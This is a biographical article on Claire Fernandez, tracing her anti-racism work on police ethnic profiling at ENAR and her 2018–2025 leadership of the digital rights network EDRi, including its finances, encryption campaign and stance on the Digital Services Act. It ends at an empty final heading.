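# Claire Fernandez: from human rights and anti-racism work to leading European Digital Rights

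## Career before EDRi and the campaign against ethnic profiling

Claire Fernandez is a human rights campaigner who was Executive Director of European Digital Rights (EDRi) from 19 November 2018 until 2025. EDRi, which has an office in Brussels, is a network of more than 50 civil society organisations that campaigns on EU technology law. She came to EDRi from the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), a network of anti-racist organisations that lobbies the EU institutions.

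### How an EU law is made

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each decide what to change. Their negotiators meet behind closed doors, with the Commission present, until they agree on a common text, and both institutions vote on it. This can take years. *EU legislation and policies to address racial and ethnic discrimination* (de Groot, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, follows the revision of the Victims' Rights Directive. The Commission proposed the revision in 2023, negotiators reached agreement in December 2025, and Parliament adopted the text on 21 May 2026. Governments must still write the directive into national law.

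Campaign groups try to influence the Commission early, while it is consulting and has not yet committed to a draft. Later they suggest amendments to friendly MEPs and ask their member organisations to lobby ministers at home. The closing negotiations are the hardest stage to influence because few people take part. Groups also press for measures short of legislation, such as guidelines, strategies and the joint statements that ministers issue as "Council conclusions". These measures are not binding, but governments agree to them more readily, and they make up nearly everything the EU has done about ethnic profiling.

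### Posts from 2008 to 2018

The fullest account of Fernandez's early career is *Welcoming our new Executive Director Claire Fernandez!* (2018), a friendly announcement by her new employer, EDRi. She took a master's degree in human rights at the Robert Schuman University in Strasbourg. From 2008 to 2010 she worked in Bosnia and Kosovo for the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental security body, advising local authorities on good governance and minority rights.

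She then became an adviser to the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. According to Europewatchdog's *The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights*, the Commissioner advises states, points out shortcomings in their law and practice, and publishes country reports. The Commissioner cannot compel a government to act. Thomas Hammarberg of Sweden held the post from 2006 to 2012, so Fernandez probably worked under him.

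Fernandez then took on two assignments as an independent consultant. In one, she led a campaign on reform of the European Court of Human Rights for the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros. The court, also in Strasbourg, hears complaints by individuals against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Her consultancy fell between 2010 and early 2013, when governments were negotiating changes to the court, and the campaign was presumably about those changes. The court had a backlog of more than 150,000 applications. Some governments, Britain's above all, also wanted the judges to defer more to national parliaments and courts. Human rights organisations feared that new filters would shut out people with good complaints.

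Her other assignment was to revise the Commissioner's report on the human rights of Roma. This was most likely *Human Rights of Roma and Travellers in Europe*, which UNHCR (2017) lists under February 2012. According to Open Society Foundations' *Thomas Hammarberg*, it covered abuses including racially motivated violence, the conduct of police and courts, and forced sterilisation.

Fernandez joined ENAR in February 2013. EDRi calls her ENAR's Deputy Director, while HuffPost UK calls her "Deputy Director for Policy". *Claire Fernandez*, a profile by SOMO, the Dutch research organisation on whose supervisory board she sat, calls her "Deputy Director of Programmes". These may be successive titles or loose names for one job. None of the posts EDRi listed was in technology policy, though ENAR and EDRi had worked together on illegal online content earlier in 2018.

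ENAR was founded in 1998 to be a partner that the European Commission could consult. It also took EU money. ENAR (2012) credited an EU programme, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Open Society Foundations with supporting one of its reports on racism. The Open Society Foundations had been Fernandez's client and became ENAR's partner in the campaign on policing, so the organisations that support one another's claims below had ties to each other.

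### The 2016 article on ethnic profiling

Fernandez made the case against ethnic profiling in openDemocracy's *Widespread ethnic profiling by police*, which she wrote jointly with fellow campaigners Mitchell Esajas of the New Urban Collective in the Netherlands, Karen Taylor of the Initiative for Black People in Germany, and Momodou Jallow of the Pan-African Movement for Justice in Sweden.

The article is undated, but the four mention a meeting on profiling in the European Parliament "last week", the first there since 2009. ENAR's *Round table on ethnic profiling* (2016) dates that meeting to 6 December 2016, so the article is from mid-December. Four MEPs from the Greens, Socialists and Conservatives hosted the meeting. The contact address on the invitation begins with "claire", so Fernandez probably helped organise it.

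Officers engage in ethnic profiling, on ENAR's definition, when they choose whom to suspect by generalising from race, ethnicity, religion or national origin. Acting on a person's own behaviour, or on objective evidence, is not profiling. To show how common the practice was, Fernandez and her co-authors gave three main figures:

- In the United Kingdom, the rate of police stops was six times as high for Black people as for White people, and nearly twice as high for Asians.
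- In Granada, in Spain, Roma were 12 times more likely than White people to be stopped.
- At EU airports, 79% of border guards rated ethnicity a helpful sign for recognising people trying to enter irregularly, before speaking to them.

They named no study for any of these. The British and Spanish figures also appear, in nearly the same words, in *European Union Must Address Widespread Ethnic Profiling by Police* (2016), a press release that the Open Society Justice Initiative, the legal arm of the Open Society Foundations, issued jointly with ENAR on the day of the round table. The press release also gives no source, and it omits the airport figure. A reader of the two texts therefore cannot tell which years the ratios cover, how many stops they are based on, or whom the researchers counted as available to be stopped. The last of these matters because a ratio based on the resident population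 can differ widely from one based on the people on the street when officers were at work.

The numbers come from Britain and Spain because, according to the press release, most EU countries kept no record of stops that did not end in arrest. The exceptions were police forces in England and Wales and some Spanish municipalities. For Belgium, the four authors could say only that profiling of young men of North African or African background had risen since the Paris and Brussels terrorist attacks, without giving a figure.

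Later surveys by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) support the general picture, though not the particular ratios. In FRA's *Stop discrimination and ethnic profiling in Europe*, 34% of ethnic minority respondents had experienced a police search or identity check, compared with 14% of people generally. De Groot reports that 26% of the people of African descent in FRA's 2023 survey had been stopped by police in the previous five years. Of those, 58% thought the latest stop was racially motivated, ranging from 22% in Luxembourg to 69% in Germany.

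Respondents can be wrong about an officer's motives, but the circumstances of the stops are harder to dismiss. De Groot notes that in Greece, 94% of police stops among the general population involved someone using a vehicle, including a bicycle, while 78% of the South Asian immigrants and descendants of immigrants whom police stopped were on foot. Police may stop a driver for speeding or a broken light, but they usually have less reason to stop a pedestrian, apart from appearance.

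### Injustice and security

Fernandez and her co-authors made two arguments. The first is that profiling is unjust because it breaches fundamental rights and leaves innocent people humiliated and afraid, some of them several times a week. It also leads onlookers to see a whole group as criminal. This argument relies on statistics for little more than showing that profiling happens, and it would hold even if profiling caught more offenders.

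The other argument, which depends more on evidence, is that profiling fails as security policy. The paper claimed that officers who suspect an entire group will overlook dangerous people outside it, that discriminatory counter-terrorism stops had produced "few terrorism charges and no convictions", and that people who feel targeted stop helping the police.

The usual test of the claim about missed offenders is the hit rate, the share of stops that lead to an arrest or other formal action. Suppose officers stop 1,000 Roma and 1,000 other people and find an offence 50 times in each group. The hit rate is 5% for both, so ethnicity did not help the officers identify offenders. If they find 50 offences among the Roma and 80 among the others, profiling Roma leads them to focus on the group in which stops find fewer offences. If the figures are reversed, ethnicity did have some predictive value,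 and a critic of profiling has to argue from justice or longer-term damage instead. Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) states flatly that reliance on profiling does not improve hit rates. That may well be right, but the claim comes from ENAR's campaign partner, and the article contains no hit rates.

The point about terrorism convictions is weaker than it looks, because terrorists are so rare that almost any programme of street stops will catch next to none of them, whether or not officers choose people by ethnicity. Blaming the profiling would require a comparison with stops made on other grounds, which the paper does not include. It also does not address the objection that visible stops might deter people without producing a charge.

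The claim about trust has the best support, some of it from outside the campaign. FRA found that trust in public authorities is significantly lower among minority respondents who have experienced profiling, and that only 46% of minorities said the police had treated them respectfully, against 80% of people generally. Cause could run partly in the other direction, since someone who already distrusts the police may be quicker to see a stop as profiling. *Challenging Ethnic Profiling in Europe* (2021), published by the Open Society Justice Initiative, again an interested party, asserts that distrust also harms security because people don't report crimes or pass on tips. That link is plausible, and a police chief would find it the hardest part of the security case to dismiss.

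The article uses the airport figure to show that border guards think in ethnic terms, and the figure supports that. But it also means that four in five of the guards believed ethnicity helped them do their job, which contradicts the security argument. The guards could be wrong, and they were asked about irregular entry, where ethnicity may correlate with nationality to some degree, rather than about terrorism or street crime. The article should have addressed their belief but doesn't.

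### National policing and EU powers

The four authors wrote that the EU had been reluctant to act on the ground that policing is a national competence, meaning that the treaties leave it to the member states. They answered that profiling is discrimination, over which the EU does have competence, and that the EU was already increasingly involved in police cooperation and border control. The joint press release added that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its 2008 Framework Decision on racism and its 2000 Racial Equality Directive already outlaw racial discrimination.

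That answer is only partly convincing. De Groot lists the areas in which the Racial Equality Directive requires states to forbid discrimination, which include employment, training, social protection, social advantages, education, and goods and services including housing, but not policing. The Framework Decision is mainly about incitement to hatred and racist motives for crime. The Charter binds national authorities only when they are applying EU law, as in a check at the EU's external border, but generally not in an ordinary stop on a street in Granada. The treaty article on discrimination would allow new legislation within the limits of the EU's powers, but only if every government in the Council agrees.

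The authors did not ask for legislation, however. They wanted "an exchange of standards at EU level", with some governments championing the issue and the Commission, FRA and the EU's police training agency helping. The press release called more specifically for a group of experts to draw up standards, including strong prohibitions on profiling, data collection on stops, and training for officers. Governments can agree on such guidance without giving up any control over their police, so the objection about competence is much weaker against it.

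### What the EU has done since

Parliament called for an end to racial profiling in several resolutions between 2019 and 2022, none of which binds a police force. FRA published a guide to help officers avoid unlawful profiling. *Study to support the preparation of an EU initiative* (Adamis-Császár, Csonta and colleagues, 2022), ordered by the Commission and completed that July, examined possible gaps in the law on racial discrimination. No EU law against profiling in ordinary policing has followed.

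The strongest legal progress came from the European Court of Human Rights, a non-EU court whose reform Fernandez had once campaigned on. According to De Groot, the court holds that authorities must investigate when someone has an arguable claim that officers targeted them for racial characteristics, and that the investigating body should be independent. In 2024 the court added that the burden of proof can shift to the state. It also warned that a country without an adequate legal and administrative framework is liable to have discriminatory identity checks.

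On 20 January 2026 the European Commission adopted an anti-racism strategy for 2026 to 2030. In *Union of Equality* (2026), the Commission accepts FRA's finding that racism in policing includes discriminatory profiling, racist communication and excessive force. It promises a "compendium of good practices" for preventing discriminatory profiling and "encourages" member states to ensure fair and evidence-based policing, backed by accountability measures. In a speech in Amsterdam, reported in Arab News' *EU anti-racism chief says discrimination deeply embedded across Europe* (2026), the EU's anti-racism coordinator said the purpose was to enforce existing laws more strictly, strengthen national action plans and address racism inside public bodies. Stricter enforcement would do little about police stops, because the Racial Equality Directive does not cover them.

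ENAR, which Fernandez had left more than seven years earlier, responded the next day. ENAR's *The new EU Anti-Racism Strategy* (2026) called the plan a missed opportunity, and Sandra Alloush, one of the network's vice-chairs, demanded "binding legal protections against police violence". In an EUobserver opinion piece, *Why Europe's anti-racism strategy fails to deliver*, the network wrote that the strategy "blindly overlooks" the need to address and prohibit discriminatory, violent policing. This criticism is partly fair, because the Commission addressed such policing in a paragraph but did not prohibit it.

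The compendium is close to the exchange of standards that Fernandez and her co-authors had asked for in their December 2016 article, but it came nine years later and without the data on stops requested in the joint press release. By then, ENAR had moved from asking for guidelines to demanding binding law. In May 2026 it published new material from eighteen months of field research. *If One is Black, One is Targeted* (2026) describes French border police checking the documents of three young Black men on a train and expelling them, while telling a white Swiss family who had left their papers at home that it was "no problem". Such testimony shows what profiling looks like but not how often it happens, and most member states still lack the records needed to measure it. EU justice ministers discussed racism again in Luxembourg on 2 October 2026, when FRA's director addressed them on a new set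 of Council conclusions.

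## Running EDRi, 2018 to 2025

Fernandez moved from an anti-racism network to EDRi, a digital rights network that had just turned 15. Its members were mostly national groups with varied interests. EDRi's *15 years of digital rights achievements* praised the network's Bulgarian member for defending privacy, the Serbian SHARE Foundation for opposing internet filters, and Wikimedia Germany for promoting open access to knowledge. A small office in Brussels dealt with the EU institutions.

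Fernandez took over from Joe McNamee and Kirsten Fiedler. In *EDRi's leadership transition* (2024), she wrote that her mandate was to lead a phase of growth, give the network a clear strategy and "burst the digital rights bubble", presumably meaning the small circle of specialists in privacy and internet law. EDRi had also put her in charge of its finances and daily management. In its *Annual Report 2019* (2020), EDRi thanks Claire Ivers as interim executive director, so Fernandez probably did not run the office for all of 2019, her first full year.

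### Budget and staff

In December 2024 Fernandez wrote that EDRi's budget had "almost tripled" since 2018 and that the Brussels team had doubled. EDRi's annual reports give these figures:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | €666,000 | €791,611 | €2,047,501 | €2,387,627 |
| Income | – | €926,099 | €2,148,620 | €2,467,057 |
| Staff | – | 11 (September 2020) | 18 full-time | 19 full-time, 1 part-time |

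The budget claim is accurate, if slightly understated, since spending in 2024 was 3.07 times the 2018 figure. Belgian prices rose by roughly a quarter over those years, so the budget grew to about two and a half times its 2018 level in real terms. The staff claim is harder to check without a headcount for 2018. EDRi would have needed about nine employees that year for 18 to be double, which is plausible because it had 11 in September 2020 after recruiting two policy advisers in 2019.

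Most of the new money went to work other than lobbying. Between 2019 and 2024, spending on advocacy rose from €257,000 to €610,000, while spending on communications and campaigns rose from €115,000 to €515,000 and on work with member organisations from about €82,000 to €436,000. EDRi may have changed its accounting categories between those years, but the pattern fits Fernandez's job of reaching a wider public. EDRi counted 2,785 press mentions in 2024, against "more than 210 press and media" in 2019, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. The number of full members rose only from 42 in 2019 to 47 in 2025. By then EDRi also had 12 affiliates, including the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, which is not a typical digital rights group.

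Fernandez delegated more of EDRi's internal management. EDRi's *Dear Claire* (2024), an open letter from board president Andrej Petrovski, credits her with strengthening a management team whose members ran their own departments, helping to set up a staff committee, and gradually introducing a four-day week. The letter is a farewell tribute, but EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) confirms that EDRi made the four-day week official policy in 2024, after a pilot, and wrote it into employment contracts. EDRi did not report how the pilot affected workloads or output.

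Keeping the larger network united was also harder. At the 2024 General Assembly in Crete, members disagreed about acceptable behaviour and language at EDRi meetings. EDRi referred to "breaches" without describing them, and passed the matter to a working group on disputes. The assembly adopted guidelines for constructive dialogue and agreed that EDRi would not associate with people or organisations that oppose democracy or work against the rights of certain groups. This rule leaves EDRi with fewer politicians to work with in the European Parliament, which moved to the right in June 2024.

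### The first strategy and the encryption campaign

Fernandez calls the plan for 2020 to 2024 EDRi's "first ever multi-annual strategy". But in their foreword to the 2019 annual report, she and Anna Fielder, then board president, described 2019 as the last year of a "four-year strategy cycle". The earlier plan may have been less formal.

EDRi began work on its new strategy in March 2019, four months after Fernandez arrived. It held more than 50 consultations inside and outside the network, surveyed its members twice and ran a workshop at the General Assembly. The discussions focused on who holds power over technology and how to change that. The Brussels office was already meeting groups outside its usual circle, including trade unions concerned about platform workers and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants.

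Fernandez says EDRi's campaign on encryption drew the largest public response. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online that would let authorities order a messaging service to search its users' communications for abuse material. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a service under such an order would have to weaken the encryption or inspect messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. EDRi argued that either method would subject everybody to surveillance, including people suspected of nothing. Supporters of scanning could answer that encryption also benefits abusers, and that a service can't report crimes in messages it can't see. Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, said the choice was not between scanning and doing nothing, and called for "structural solutions" to abuse.

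EDRi concentrated on the Council, where governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law of this kind. It published open letters, ran an informal newsletter for allies, met national officials and asked supporters to write to their governments. It also paid members to campaign in their own countries. In 2024 it gave them €85,300, mainly for work on encryption, and nearly half went to groups in Central and Eastern Europe. According to EDRi, ten governments said publicly in December 2024 that the law would not advance unless it ruled out mass surveillance or protected encryption.

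Fernandez wrote that EDRi and its partners had mobilised over 200,000 people for encryption and private communication, but did not explain how they had counted them. In November 2025, after she had left, the Council adopted a formal position that dropped mandatory scanning. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls this the "least bad possible position" and the network's own influence "evident". EDRi was clearly one of the main organised opponents, but not the only source of pressure. An independent campaign, fightchatcontrol.eu, had prompted a surge of messages to MEPs, and a petition by EDRi's German member Digitale Gesellschaft and an allied campaign collected over 363,000 signatures within days.

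### The Tech and Society Summit

On 1 October 2024 EDRi and 41 other organisations held the Tech and Society Summit in Brussels for more than 350 people, including MEPs, officials and journalists. The hosts included consumer, environmental, health and social justice groups. Fernandez (2024) had announced the summit as an invitation-only exchange with the EU's new decision-makers in *Meet Europe’s largest digital rights network shaping EU tech policy*, a sponsored article in The Parliament Magazine. The programme included platform enforcement, climate, defence, policing and migration.

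Seven MEPs accepted petitions, with over 40,000 supporters, calling for technology policy to put "people, democracy and the planet" first. In November, 48 organisations jointly called for more transparency and a larger role for civil society in making EU technology policy. The summit showed that EDRi could bring many kinds of organisation together, which had been part of Fernandez's mandate. Its effect on policy was less visible. A year later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which EDRi opposed.

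EDRi (2025) describes the event as the first technology policy summit in Brussels "not financed by Big Tech corporations". Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a summit. EDRi's annual conference, Privacy Camp, had brought more than 240 people to Brussels that January, and the sponsors it thanked were the EU's data protection supervisor and smaller companies, such as providers of private browsing services.

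### Funders and independence

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grant-maker, has given EDRi $1.02 million since 2022 toward the summit and general running costs. Money for running costs leaves the recipient free to choose its work, so it threatens independence less than a grant tied to a project.

EDRi's independence depends on having many funders, because it raises little money of its own. In 2024, 20 foundations provided 82% of its income, while member and observer fees and individual donations provided about 7.5%. The largest grant, €232,500 from the Adessium Foundation, made up 11% of income, a smaller share than the 18% that the Open Society Foundations provided in 2019. EDRi had €805,000 in reserve at the end of 2024, enough to survive the loss of any one funder.

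A general withdrawal of foundation funding would be much more serious for EDRi, which relied on foundations more heavily in 2024 than in 2019, when they supplied 68% of its income. MacArthur, the Ford Foundation and two Open Society bodies together gave about a quarter of its income in 2024. In 2025 EDRi's board and managers took refresher training on the requirements of American donors.

Companies gave less, but their donations are more awkward for an organisation that presents itself as a counterweight to corporate lobbying. Microsoft and Twitter each gave €15,000 in 2019, and Apple gave €30,000 in 2024. The 2019 donations did not stop EDRi from later joining complaints against LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and, according to EDRi (2026), against X, formerly Twitter.

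In 2025 Vodafone Germany gave EDRi €250,000, more than any foundation did that year. EDRi had criticised mobile operators for "zero-rating", which means not charging customers for the data that selected apps use. Its Greek member had also won a case against Vodafone's Greek company over stored customer data. EDRi did not state the purpose of the donation. Fernandez left halfway through the year, so she may not have arranged it. There is no evidence that any funder changed an EDRi position. Funders more likely influence which subjects EDRi has the staff to cover, since some, such as the European AI & Society Fund, pay for work in a particular field.

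### The decolonising programme

Control over funding was also a central question in the decolonising programme, which EDRi led with the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), an organisation that supports court cases on digital rights. Fernandez counts the programme among the achievements of her term. The two organisations began work on it in 2019, according to their *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (2021). DFF's *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe Programme* names DFF's founder, Nani Jansen Reventlow, as the initiator.

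In 2020 the organisers consulted groups working on social, racial and climate justice, then digital rights organisations and some of their funders, and held a first gathering that December. At DFF's strategy meeting in 2021, participants described a gap between the field and the people it was supposed to serve. For many communities the main digital problem was getting a device, or the electricity to run it, but established organisations tended to treat injustice as a technical fault that technology could fix. Grassroots groups also struggled to deal with larger organisations as equals and missed out on joint funding bids.

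From June 2021 to December 2022, 30 participants designed a programme through working groups on funding, partnerships, public engagement and the field's priorities. Laurence Meyer of DFF and Sarah Chander of EDRi presented the resulting draft in *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe* (2023). Fernandez was one of ten people who reviewed and edited their text, which was not a formal position of either organisation.

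"Decolonising" here did not refer to a country gaining independence. Digital Freedom Fund's *Decolonising Digital Rights* defines it as a process that recognises that racism, sexism and other forms of oppression have roots in colonial history, and that challenges the structures maintaining them. Meyer and Chander turned this into practical proposals:

- An annual summer school at which racial, social and economic justice groups would set priorities for digital rights work and write a manifesto.
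- A "learning and design lab" in which funders, grantees and community experts would redesign applications, funding decisions and evaluation.
- Paid go-betweens, called "movement doulas", to connect community groups with digital rights organisations.
- Technical help for grassroots movements from people with digital skills.
- Research on the colonial roots of the foundations that fund digital rights in Europe, with recommendations for reparations.

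The last proposal could have applied to EDRi's own donors. The draft also listed signs that power was shifting, such as shared decision-making and collective control over grants, but set no targets or deadlines for them, so it would be hard to tell whether the programme had worked.

The draft's reading list includes one criticism of the whole approach. *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), by the scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, argues that decolonisation means returning land and life to Indigenous peoples, and that using the word for other kinds of reform lets people feel absolved without giving anything up. The draft partly answers this by going beyond better representation and calling for material reparations to exploited communities and lands, and for a drastic change in who controls resources. But most of the activities it proposes are meetings, research, training and changes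 to grant-making, which are the kind of reform Tuck and Yang object to.

Two of the organisers, Meyer and Chander, raised a different objection, writing that EDRi and Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), given their power in the field, "may not be the best placed" to lead the work in the long run. DFF's *Annual Report 2023* records that, after a public consultation, the finished programme launched quietly in Brussels in October 2023 under a new name, "A Vision for Digital Justice Organising in Europe". In 2024 a separate body, Weaving Liberation, took it over. The separation is incomplete, because DFF hosts the new body, and its contacts appear to be Meyer and Salmana Ahmed, who both worked on the draft.

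EDRi adopted one similar practice in late 2024, when it appointed a committee of member representatives and outside experts to help design a new grant scheme, so the office no longer controlled the process alone. EDRi's grants to other organisations exceeded €200,000 in 2025, but every recipient that EDRi lists was already in its network, and none was primarily a racial justice organisation. The scheme did more to share power among digital rights groups than to move money to the communities the programme was meant to serve.

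### The 2025–2030 strategy

Fernandez's last large task was a second five-year plan. *The EDRi network adopts its 2025-2030 Strategy* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a year of preparation in which EDRi reviewed more than 30 outside reports, conducted 45 interviews and analysed two questionnaires. It consulted EU policymakers, coalition partners and industry representatives, among others. Members then commented on drafts in four rounds over five months, and 75% of members and affiliates took part. That is a high rate for a network made up largely of small organisations, although it does not show how many agreed with the strategy. The General Assembly adopted the strategy in Paris in May 2025.

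Three of the five objectives concern policy: resisting surveillance, strengthening democratic accountability and participation, and reducing the dominance of the largest technology companies while promoting public-interest alternatives. The fourth is to build a resilient network, and the fifth is to contribute to wider social change in Europe and beyond. The strategy is also EDRi's first to adopt decolonial principles explicitly, so EDRi kept the idea after it stopped co-leading the programme.

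For the first time, EDRi also described several possible futures to compare events against, and it plans to evaluate the strategy halfway through. The objectives are broad enough to cover almost anything EDRi might do. Fernandez presented the first three as largely defensive, because the EU had begun to reopen laws that the network had helped to shape.

### Departure and later work

On 4 December 2024, Fernandez announced that she would leave in summer 2025. Petrovski wrote that Fernandez had always said she would stay five or six years. In May 2025, EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025) named Sinha as her successor. Sinha had headed the Centre for Internet and Society in India and written about surveillance and caste discrimination.

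Fernandez left in June, and Sinha started in December. In between, the heads of policy, campaigns and membership ran EDRi together, with help from the senior finance officer and two board members. The office kept working through those months, which supports Petrovski's claim that Fernandez had built a management team able to lead without her.

In her announcement, she said she would look for work in civil society, particularly where human rights meet social and climate justice. She joined SOMO's supervisory board while she was at EDRi. In an undated announcement, SOMO said her knowledge of the technology sector would help it expand its research on Big Tech. SOMO gave EDRi €4,000 in 2024, too little to matter much even if she was already on its board. SOMO still lists her as a board member, but the same profile calls her EDRi's executive director, so the listing may be out of date.

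## Online hate speech and the Digital Services Act

Anti-racism groups such as ENAR hear from people who receive racist abuse online and want someone to deal with it, while digital rights groups such as EDRi fear that whoever gains the power to delete abuse will also delete lawful speech. ENAR and EDRi tried to reconcile these concerns in June 2018, when Fernandez was ENAR's deputy director. She returned to the problem in 2021 as head of EDRi, while the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on how online platforms must treat users and handle illegal content.

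### The 2018 principles

In 2018 the European Commission was consulting the public on illegal content online, and ENAR and EDRi responded with a joint paper. In EDRi's *Position Paper* (2018), which summarises it, EDRi accused the Commission of running a "public relations regime" that counted how many posts companies deleted and how quickly, while pushing them to do the work of police and courts. The two networks proposed four principles:

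- Restrictions on content must be predictable, with real accountability for them.
- Decisions need a neutral assessment and should not rest entirely with private companies, which may have conflicts of interest.
- Every measure needs evidence behind it and a later review.
- Different problems need different solutions. Racist content that may be criminal should go to competent, properly funded law enforcement authorities.

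ENAR's *Holistic approach to tackling illegal content online* says that victims need redress and recommends education programmes and counter-narratives as more meaningful than "quick removal".

The last principle is the most awkward for ENAR, which had long accused police forces of discrimination. People whom the police keep stopping because of their skin colour may doubt that officers will take their complaints about racist posts seriously. Police investigations are also slow, and the principles do not cover what a platform should do with a post in the meantime.

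### What Didier proposed

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. In the European Parliament, the Internal Market Committee took the lead, and the Legal Affairs Committee gave it an opinion. Geoffroy Didier, a French member of the centre-right European People's Party, drafted that opinion as rapporteur.

In the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2021), Didier said he wanted the law to cover every service with an important role in spreading illegal content, including search engines, live-streaming and messaging services. He was also worried about online marketplaces, citing investigations in which 63% of the products on ten large sites broke EU rules. Because most big platforms have their European base in a few countries, he wanted authorities in other countries to have powers over them too.

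The most controversial part was the deadlines for removing illegal content once a company knew about it: 30 minutes for a live sports or entertainment broadcast, 24 hours for content that could seriously harm public policy, security or health, and 72 hours for everything else. Didier gave no reason for them in the written justification. There is an obvious case for speed, since a pirated football broadcast loses most of its value when the match ends and a threat can spread widely within hours.

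The opinion also contained measures that digital rights groups wanted. Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate Party MEP who handled the file for the Greens, credited it in a press release, *Digital Services Act*, with a right to use services anonymously and a ban on behavioural advertising. He still opposed the opinion, and blamed the rest of it on "massive lobbying by the content and rights holder industry".

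### The argument of "A losing game"

The day before the committee voted, Fernandez (2021) wrote in *A losing game* that Didier's proposals were so harmful that EDRi had serious concerns about whether MEPs should reject the opinion altogether. The article first appeared in The Parliament Magazine.

Fernandez began with the harm that online abuse does. The organisers of an EDRi workshop on how biometric surveillance affects Roma and Sinti had to consider moderating the chat to protect participants from racist abuse. She also cited Amnesty International's finding that women of colour, women with disabilities, and queer and trans women are primary targets of gender-based violence online. Because such abuse drives people out of public debate, she believes free expression requires action against it.

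She objected to making removal the main remedy because she thought marginalised users would be the most likely to lose their posts. She pointed to sex workers, after the subscription site OnlyFans suddenly announced a ban on sexual content, and to Black women and campaigners for body acceptance, whose posts platforms often take down. She gave no removal rates for any group. The OnlyFans example also fits her argument poorly, because the company blamed its banks for the ban and dropped it within a week, and most of the content was lawful. The episode shows how arbitrarily a company can threaten people's income, but not what happens when a law requires it to remove illegal posts.

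A company that faces liability for keeping an illegal post, but not for deleting a lawful one, will tend to delete when in doubt. Hurried moderators are then more likely to misjudge slang, reclaimed insults or discussion of sex. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, an EDRi affiliate, has gathered evidence of "shadowbanning", in which a platform quietly makes an account's posts harder to find, and of users having no effective way to appeal.

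Fernandez also claimed that the DSA would strengthen the largest companies. She said they would decide what was acceptable, and that their new duties to manage risks would encourage them to use more artificial intelligence. These duties may not strengthen them, however, because they apply only to very large platforms and so impose costs that smaller rivals avoid. The deadlines support her claim better. EDRi's *Warning* argues that under a one-hour limit in an earlier proposal on terrorist content, small platforms would lack the staff to act in time, and nobody would have time to ask a court or independent authority first.

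She also distrusted the arrangements around the law, such as codes of conduct like the one on hate speech that the Commission had agreed with technology companies. These codes avoid democratic scrutiny and rely on trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms prioritise. Fernandez warned that these organisations might be remote from grassroots concerns or dependent on the EU or a government. The worry is reasonable, though her former employer, ENAR, also took EU money, and a strict test of independence could have excluded it.

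Two of Fernandez's criticisms of Didier need qualifying. She accused him of treating private chats like public posts, but the opinion the committee adopted exempted private or non-commercial messaging. Patrick Breyer replied that the exemption could not work because a service would have to read a message to know its purpose. Fernandez also wrote that Didier had alienated many of the committee's senior digital experts. He certainly faced opposition, and Breyer's *Upcoming vote on Digital Services Act in JURI committee* describes rival amendments that he and colleagues from the liberal and social democratic groups put to the vote. But Didier won by 15 votes to 9, according to Agence Europe's *Geoffroy Didier’s DSA draft opinion report adopted by Parliament Committee*.

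Others criticized the same deadlines as too slow. In the Counter Extremism Project's *CEP Statement On EU Vote To Take Down Illegal Sports Streams*, Lucinda Creighton, an adviser to the group, complained that MEPs had put licensed content first and would let dangerous material stay online for up to 24 hours. A law that protects a football broadcast 48 times as fast as a person receiving threats is hard to defend, whichever side one takes on removal.

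### Her alternatives

Fernandez wanted independent human rights impact assessments, involving representatives of affected groups, before any new law or proactive measure. She called restorative justice "promising". Applied to moderation, it would consider the needs of the victim, the offender and their community instead of only punishing the offender. She also endorsed proposals by EDRi's Polish member Panoptykon for recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see) that do not rely on tracking data and that let users decide what appears in their feeds.

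Restorative justice needs an identifiable offender who is willing to take part, so it could work in a small forum or between classmates but not against a crowd of anonymous accounts. Giving users control over what they see would help people avoid abuse, but those who enjoy hateful content could choose more of it. As in 2018, there was no solution for victims who want an illegal post removed the same day.

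### Does advertising amplify hatred?

Fernandez's central claim was that the "root causes" of the amplification of toxic content lie in the platforms' business model. Companies collect data on users to sell targeted advertising, and they sell more of it when they hold users' attention for longer. Hateful material holds attention, so the software promotes it.

In a 2023 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed showed users more anger and more hostility towards political opponents than a chronological feed did. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. Those users saw less uncivil language on Facebook but more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and their political attitudes hardly changed over three months. Ranking for engagement can therefore amplify hostility,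 but removing it has drawbacks and may not make people less polarised.

Neither experiment tested whether advertising is the cause. A platform funded by subscriptions would also want people to keep coming back. One that matched adverts to the subject of a page, without tracking anybody, would still earn more from longer visits, so a ban on tracking would protect privacy without removing the incentive that Fernandez blamed. Advertisers can also give platforms a reason to limit hatred, because many do not want their brands next to racist posts. An owner's politics evidently matter too. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in 2022, he dissolved its trust and safety council and cut its election integrity team by half, even though advertisers were leaving. Advertising plausibly contributes to the amplification of hatred, but the evidence does not establish that it is the "root cause".

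### What the final law contains

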